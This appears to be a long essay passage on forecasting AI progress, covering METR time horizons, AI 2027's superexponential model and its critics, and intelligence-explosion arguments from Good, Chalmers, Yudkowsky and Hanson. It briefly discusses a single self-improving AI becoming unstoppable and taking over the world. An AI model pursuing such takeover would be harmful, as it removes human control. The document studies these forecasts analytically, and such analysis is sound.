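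Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with one of Cotra's colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to fit two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

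The flat stretch confirms part of what the sceptics said in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. During that time OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through what Aschenbrenner had called unhobbling, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He was right to expect large gains in ability, but he expected much of them to come from smooth growth in effective compute, which hardly appears in OpenAI's loss.

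Researchers disagree about why the loss then fell so fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the work, although he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of computers grew. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could use all the improvements and computers at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

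Tests of ability show a similar pattern. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad index of tests roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady, faster rate, but a graph of the best model from any company makes the whole field seem to accelerate twice.

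Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The newer tokens are longer on average and so harder to guess, which would have hidden some of the early progress and made the flat stretch look flatter. The change could not explain the fall in 2026, because it came two years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

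How much effective compute the scaling law implies for this fall depends on the lowest possible loss, or floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows. With α = 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 37 times the effective compute if the floor is zero and about 9,000 times if it is 0.5. Aschenbrenner's rate of tenfold growth a year would have given about 3,000 times since GPT-4. The published losses are therefore compatible with that rate and with one far below it.

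Pachocki adds that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This may be true, but it makes his measure hard to use as evidence against his view, because he can say that models are becoming much more intelligent whether the loss keeps falling quickly or starts falling more slowly.

The break is awkward for people who extrapolate, even though it went in the direction most of them hoped for or feared. Someone who extended OpenAI's line at the beginning of 2026, when the loss was about 0.9, would have expected the loss to reach 0.76 in 2032, but it got there within the year. Extrapolation could also predict progress too early, and the new line covers less than a year of models. If gw is right, the new line should flatten when OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements.

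The sceptics who thought that pretraining had reached the top of its S-curve were also extrapolating. They described the slowdown accurately but assumed it would last, and progress resumed after a three-year plateau. There may still be a ceiling, but the sceptics need a reason to put it at a particular level, such as the cost of electricity or the randomness of text, just as Kurzweil needed a reason to expect the next technology to arrive on time.

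Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. He says he doesn't know what the abilities will be. Yudkowsky, commenting on the graph, wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

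## Extending a curve of measured ability

Loss and effective compute are poor guides to what work a model can do. Test scores have a different weakness, which is that AI systems reach the top of most tests within a few years, and nobody can compare a score on an old test with a score on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example that in 2013 someone could have used past results to estimate speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016.

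In March 2025, METR proposed putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons became famous well beyond AI research. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Indian Express, 2026) calls it perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the world's stock market.

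### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of these, 66 are single steps lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks lasting between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research tasks lasting eight hours each. One of the easiest, which takes three seconds, is to pick out which of four file names is a shell script (a short program of commands). In a 56-minute task, the person or AI works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. A computer scores every task.

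Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. METR used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the length of each task, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without human times. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. In the other 272, according to a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time.

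Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With β = 0.86, a system with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

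A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success can differ widely from one to the next. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

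The horizon of the best systems rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Growth appeared faster from 2024 onward, but they had few models from that period.

### The measurements of 2026

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

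| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR reported that the larger set was nearly exhausted too by February. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The 95% interval for Claude Opus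 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

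Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate of the time horizon than in any single model's horizon. If tasks of a given length happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) qualify this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis that estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that there is no reason to expect the relation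 between length and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than those METR had tested.

### From an hour to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month because new employees start to become useful after about that long. The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. Going from one hour to 167 takes

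log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, that would take 52 months, until July 2029. At four months per doubling, roughly the rate since 2024, it would take 30 months, until September 2027. The paper's own central estimate was mid-2029, or 2027 if the recent trend continued.

The faster trend has been more accurate. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 32. METR's new figure is about 40 hours. At the current rate, the horizon would double twice more, to a working month, in about seven months.

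Cotra, who had joined METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND report that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. If the trend holds, AI will be able to do this in 2027, at least in the sense of succeeding half the time on the kind of task METR uses.

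METR fits an exponential curve rather than an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in such early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. As with computing power, the lack of slowing so far doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

### AI 2027 and growth faster than exponential

The forecasters who relied most on METR's chart belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They have called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) quotes this judgement and disagrees with it. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, and AI systems then speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around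 the end of the year. Kokotajlo's own median date at the time was 2028.

Forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model behind the first of those dates. Part of it extended METR's curve. They started from the best AI model's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes, decided how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when AI would reach it. In one version, the horizon grew exponentially. In another, to which they gave a lot of weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

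If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings then take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D(1 − 0.9^n).

The total never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. With D = 4, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This table applies the three growth rates to a 50% horizon of one hour in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
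|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 4 months, then 10% less each time | 95 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 |

Von Foerster's formula for world population also became infinite on a particular date, which was enough to show that it would fail. An infinite time horizon is less absurd, because it would mean only that no task is too long for the AI, and Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI could technically have one. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a reason to expect doubling times to shrink. An AI that can do one-day tasks may have to learn to plan and correct its own mistakes before it can do two-day tasks, but one that can work alone for a year probably needs few new skills to work alone for two years.

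There is little evidence that ability is growing faster than exponentially. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes detecting faster-than-exponential growth by checking whether the third derivative of ability is positive. Ordinary exponential growth also passes that test, since the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive when k is positive. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to show that doubling times are shrinking, and he tried his method only on simulated data.

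The computational physicist titotal attacked the forecast in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the starting point hardly matters when doubling times shrink like this. In the formula above, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks in March 2025 would still have an infinite horizon 40 months later. The date comes almost entirely from D and the 10%, so METR's measurement of what AI could do has very little effect on it. Titotal also thought that the forecasters had given this curve far too much weight based on a few short arguments. They had publicised the forecast with a graph whose curve did not come from their model. In the other half of the model, which extrapolated scores on a test of research engineering, their code did not use the curve they said they had fitted.

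Lifland replied that some of these criticisms were right, and he corrected the model. He still thought that doubling times would probably shrink at some point, and that a rough model with explicit assumptions was better than intuition alone. Titotal thought that a weak model could be worse than none, because people might believe it was rigorous and base important decisions on it. Titotal has the stronger case on the mathematics. But Lifland's argument about skills doesn't depend on the model, and nobody can test that argument properly until AI attempts tasks that take months.

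The authors have since changed their dates more than once. In November 2025 Kokotajlo put his median at around 2030. In December they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. By the spring of 2026, after a run of strong results, they had moved back towards their original dates. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

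Readers of LessWrong had started checking the curve within months of its publication. In the 2025 thread *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the superexponential line required four hours by the end of the year, and couldn't see how any company would manage that in time. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first half of 2026, only a few months late. The gap has since widened. The line projected that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person months, but METR's best measurement, at the easier 50% level, is a week. However, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving puts that part of the scenario several months ahead of schedule.

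### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, criticised AI research for half a century. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that whenever the field's leaders got a program to do something impressive, they assumed it lay on a continuous path to human intelligence, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. A chart of the heights monkeys had climbed would show real improvement, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the Moon.

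Whether this applies to METR's chart depends on whether longer tasks demand more of the abilities that general intelligence requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that they do. Their article *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in Marcus's newsletter in May 2025, praised METR's careful task design but called the premise flawed. One task, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes, and Marcus and Davis thought it odd to measure its difficulty by that time. Some tasks that people do in seconds are hard for AI. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), gives simple spatial reasoning as an example and notes that AI can quickly do other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

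Nguyen and Fithian's results are relevant here. For METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts AI success well overall. But when METR applied the method to questions about videos, it found only a weak relation, and other researchers have found that human time predicts AI success poorly across a broad range of economically useful work. So the scale measures something real about software, but a forecaster can't assume it works for every kind of job.

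The paper also offers some evidence against the comparison with the monkey. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts by two models. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, even though it was failing at harder tasks. Noticing a mistake and trying something else is useful in almost any job. Going from two-second tasks to tasks that take a working week requires about 16 doublings, and AI systems had to acquire several abilities of this kind along the way. By 2026 they could also prove famous theorems, and tasks with checkable answers don't get much longer or harder than that.

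Dreyfus warns against an inference, but he doesn't identify where progress will stop. To do that, a critic has to name an ability that isn't improving with the others, and METR's November update suggests that judgement is a candidate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers find it harder to apply to judgement. But a failure in November 2026 doesn't show that judgement has stopped improving, and METR will have to repeat these tests on later models to find out.

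### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, because reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. He adds that Claude Mythos Preview had plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% success, and even more at 95%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both doubled at nearly the same rate (every 204 and 207 days, respectively). A fivefold difference is about 2.3 doublings, so someone who requires an 80% success rate should expect each milestone about 16 months later than someone who accepts 50% if the doubling time is seven months, or about eight months later if it is 3.6 months.

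METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take a great many very short tasks. Its formula with β = 0.86 gives a rough estimate of about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Ord proposed a simpler model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, so its success rate has a half-life, the task length over which it falls by half. In that model the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter. A system with a two-hour 50% horizon could then do tasks with 99% reliability only up to 35 seconds long by METR's formula, or 1.7 minutes by Ord's model. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised. If the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, however, it would reach two hours after six to eight doublings, or about two years at the current rate.

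How much reliability matters depends on whether somebody can check the result. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run an AI many times and keep an attempt that works. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when a model like METR's would predict about 60%. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because an AI that fails at a task once will often keep failing.

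### Tidy tasks

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are contrived. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real tasks: a computer can score them all, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require the AI to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers the people METR hired a small and biased sample. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

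METR had looked into some of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. For a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving on them about as fast as on the others. The researchers also gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI did about as well as its horizon predicted when the researchers measured task length by the contractors' times, and worse when they used the maintainers' times. So an experienced employee may finish a 40-hour task on METR's scale in a day or less.

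A constant error of this kind only moves the date of an exponential forecast. An eighteenfold error is 4.2 doublings, or about 15 months at the current rate. The critics' argument becomes much stronger if AI is also improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. The messiness results suggest that it isn't, but a computer had to be able to score even the messier tasks.

### Benchmarks and effects in the world

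*AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, makes the most developed case against predicting the future from benchmarks. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades.

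Benchmarks measure only the first stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they measure it badly. A test needs clear questions with easily marked answers, so it leaves out most of what makes a job difficult. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam, but a lawyer's work is very different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim both that AI is worse at real work than its scores suggest and that even a capable AI will spread slowly. The second claim could be true of a superintelligence, at least for a while, so it is more an objection to forecasts of economic change than to forecasts of ability.

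Several groups have now tested the first claim. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients had paid a total of $144,000. People judge whether a client would accept the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026), the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. The rate doubled about every three months, at least as fast as METR's horizon. When the researchers tried using AI as the judge, it overrated one model's work almost threefold.

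To test AI on open-ended research, METR had six models try to improve the record in the nanoGPT contest, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that human contestants had spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people for small improvements, but it lost that advantage at a budget of at most $3,300 because the agents ran out of good ideas sooner than people did.

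Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed them all. The group then assembled a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked AI's work by the standard it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

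That is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, and a comparison of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra strengthens it. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on real work GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own results would not have helped much. These weaknesses resemble the ones METR found in November. Kapoor responded to METR's results by welcoming the more creative tests and saying he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

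The same results also give some reason to doubt that the gap will last. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, although the higher score came from only one company's model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI to argue that the gap between extrapolations and AI's performance in actual work is growing. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* curve is off by a factor of more than 100. If both horizons grow equally fast, a 33-fold gap is a lag of only five doublings, or 18 months at the current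 rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required.

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. But it covers only about five months, and researchers choose which jobs to give an AI. As they come to trust the AI, they may give it harder and vaguer jobs of the same length, which would hold down its success rate even while it improved. METR's chart avoids this problem because METR gives every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than the work OpenAI's researchers do.

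## From human level to superintelligence

Extrapolating curves of computing power and measured ability supports, at most, a forecast of machines that can do what people do. To get from there to superintelligence, most forecasters rely on feedback. AI research is one of the things people do, so an AI that matched people could do it too, and each generation of machines could help build a better one. This argument doesn't depend on any of Kurzweil's curves.

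### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1959 report, quoted in Stafforini's collection of passages on the subject, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design an even better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

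He gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Such a machine would also surpass people at designing machines, he argued, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

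Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses people, so he doesn't explain how anyone would get there from a machine at human level. Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the improvements might get smaller and smaller.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill both gaps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

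1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers deliberate prevention, a loss of interest in building smarter machines, and disasters such as a nuclear war. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said human-level AI within 30 years would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He declined to extrapolate from hardware because he considered software the bigger obstacle.

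Chalmers's second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce geniuses by improving it. Emulating a brain has a similar limitation, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected developers either to find an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, or to use a first AI to help them find one. He gave machine learning as an example, and developers have continued to extend it since then.

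The third premise needs what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But Chalmers also imagined that a 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the gains multiply to

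1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

and the machines never become more than 21% more intelligent than the one that started the process, however many generations follow. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to attack. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also considered the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity, which Becker makes in another form. An explosion needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself. Programming might be such an ability, since better programmers can write better programs for writing programs. Other abilities would improve too only if they were connected to programming, and Chalmers thought this more plausible for doing science than for being happy. METR's finding that models are good at checkable tasks and poor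 at designing useful new tests shows why the connection matters. Programming ability might explode while judgement improved much less, and such a machine would not be superintelligent in the usual sense.

### Yudkowsky's change of argument

Yudkowsky's first version of the argument was an extrapolation of hardware. In November 1996, when he was 17, he wrote to a mailing list for extropians, a group of technological optimists, that computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, he reasoned, it will double every two years of *their* time. Their speed doubles two years after they match people, so the next two years' worth of work takes them only one year, and the one after that takes six months:

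2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after machines reach human level. The economist Robin Hanson replied the same day, 17 November, that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. The answer, posted that evening, was that once machines are as intelligent as people, extra speed is enough. This addresses Hanson's first point but not his second. If each doubling takes more work than the last, as Bloom and colleagues later found for chips, the doubling times need not add up to four years or to any finite number.

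The next day Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. Its "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity by 2021 but later stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware. On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

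By September 2007, Yudkowsky was objecting to people who mixed his view with Kurzweil's. In an essay on the "three major Singularity schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007), he gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. He named Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", as the advocate of the second school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
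| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what happens after they appear |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size |

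The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky thought their strong versions tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such AI would improve chips no faster than people do. Yudkowsky thought that once such AI existed, progress would depend on the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and today's Moore's law would stop applying.

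He compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on whether each event triggers more or less than one other on average. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more, a single improvement eventually yields ten in total and the process stops. If it leads to 1.1 more, the process continues until something else stops it. Hardware trends don't show how many further improvements each one will lead to.

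The charge of trend extrapolation therefore fits Yudkowsky's 1996 essay and the part of *AI 2027* that extended METR's time horizons. It does not fit Yudkowsky's later argument, in which he predicts a break in the trend. He also criticised others for extrapolating. In his 2021 attack on biological anchors, he said the date of AGI depends on three factors, of which a forecaster can try to extrapolate only one, the supply of computing power. Critics have sometimes overlooked this difference. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes a 2008 interview that went badly because John Horgan assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

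### The debate with Hanson

A prediction that the trend will break can't be based on the trend itself, so Yudkowsky needed another kind of evidence. In late 2008, he and Hanson argued over what that evidence could be on a blog they both wrote for, and a later book collects the exchange.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at improving one another that the company will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that better computer tools would help his team build even better ones. Engelbart's ideas were excellent and eventually spread widely, but his laboratory did not pull ahead of everyone else.

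Hanson preferred to forecast by finding a reference class, a set of similar past events, and asking what usually happened. For the arrival of machines that can do human work, he chose the two great accelerations of economic growth in human history. By his rough estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster the first time and nearly 70 times faster the second. Another acceleration in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

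Hanson argued from past growth, but he too expected substantial change. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. Hanson thought that useful minds need many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which firms develop in parallel and trade or copy, so no one team would gain a decisive lead. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI improving its own design might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or even hours.

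Yudkowsky answered that a reference class works for events with similar causes, and that nothing in Hanson's class had the relevant cause. An AI could redesign the mind that was doing the improving. Farmers and factory owners improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but they had the same kind of brain as hunters and couldn't redesign it. Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence about the returns to a better brain. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the change took a few million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. Because that change produced an animal that went to the Moon, he argued that the returns didn't seem to be diminishing.

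Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on new abstractions, such as "recursion", that nobody had tested on other cases. He was right, but his own reference class contains only two transitions, and he had to choose which features of history made them comparable to AI. Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence comes from a single species. It is also ambiguous, because chimpanzees lack language and humans without a culture to learn from don't go to the Moon either. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore come from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

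The two men debated again in 2011 without agreeing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky reduced the problem to the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself. Economists ask nearly the same question about research.

### A model of the feedback

In a common economic model of research, the growth rate of a technology depends on how much effort goes into improving it and on how hard the next improvement is to find. If A is the ability of AI systems and R is research effort, then

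growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and if it is smaller, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

While people do the research, R grows slowly, with the number of researchers. Once AI does it, R grows along with A. Setting R equal to A gives

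growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate of A now rises only if λ is larger than β. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling is assumed to take one year.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
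| 0.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |

With λ − β at 0.5, the doubling times add up to 3.4 years, after which A is infinite. Von Foerster's equation for world population is the same model with λ − β at 1, and it failed because people stopped behaving as it assumed. The infinite result here likewise means only that the model must break down at some point, perhaps when the machines run out of energy or come close to the best possible algorithms. With λ − β at zero, the model gives exponential growth, and at −0.5, full automation speeds up AI research only temporarily.

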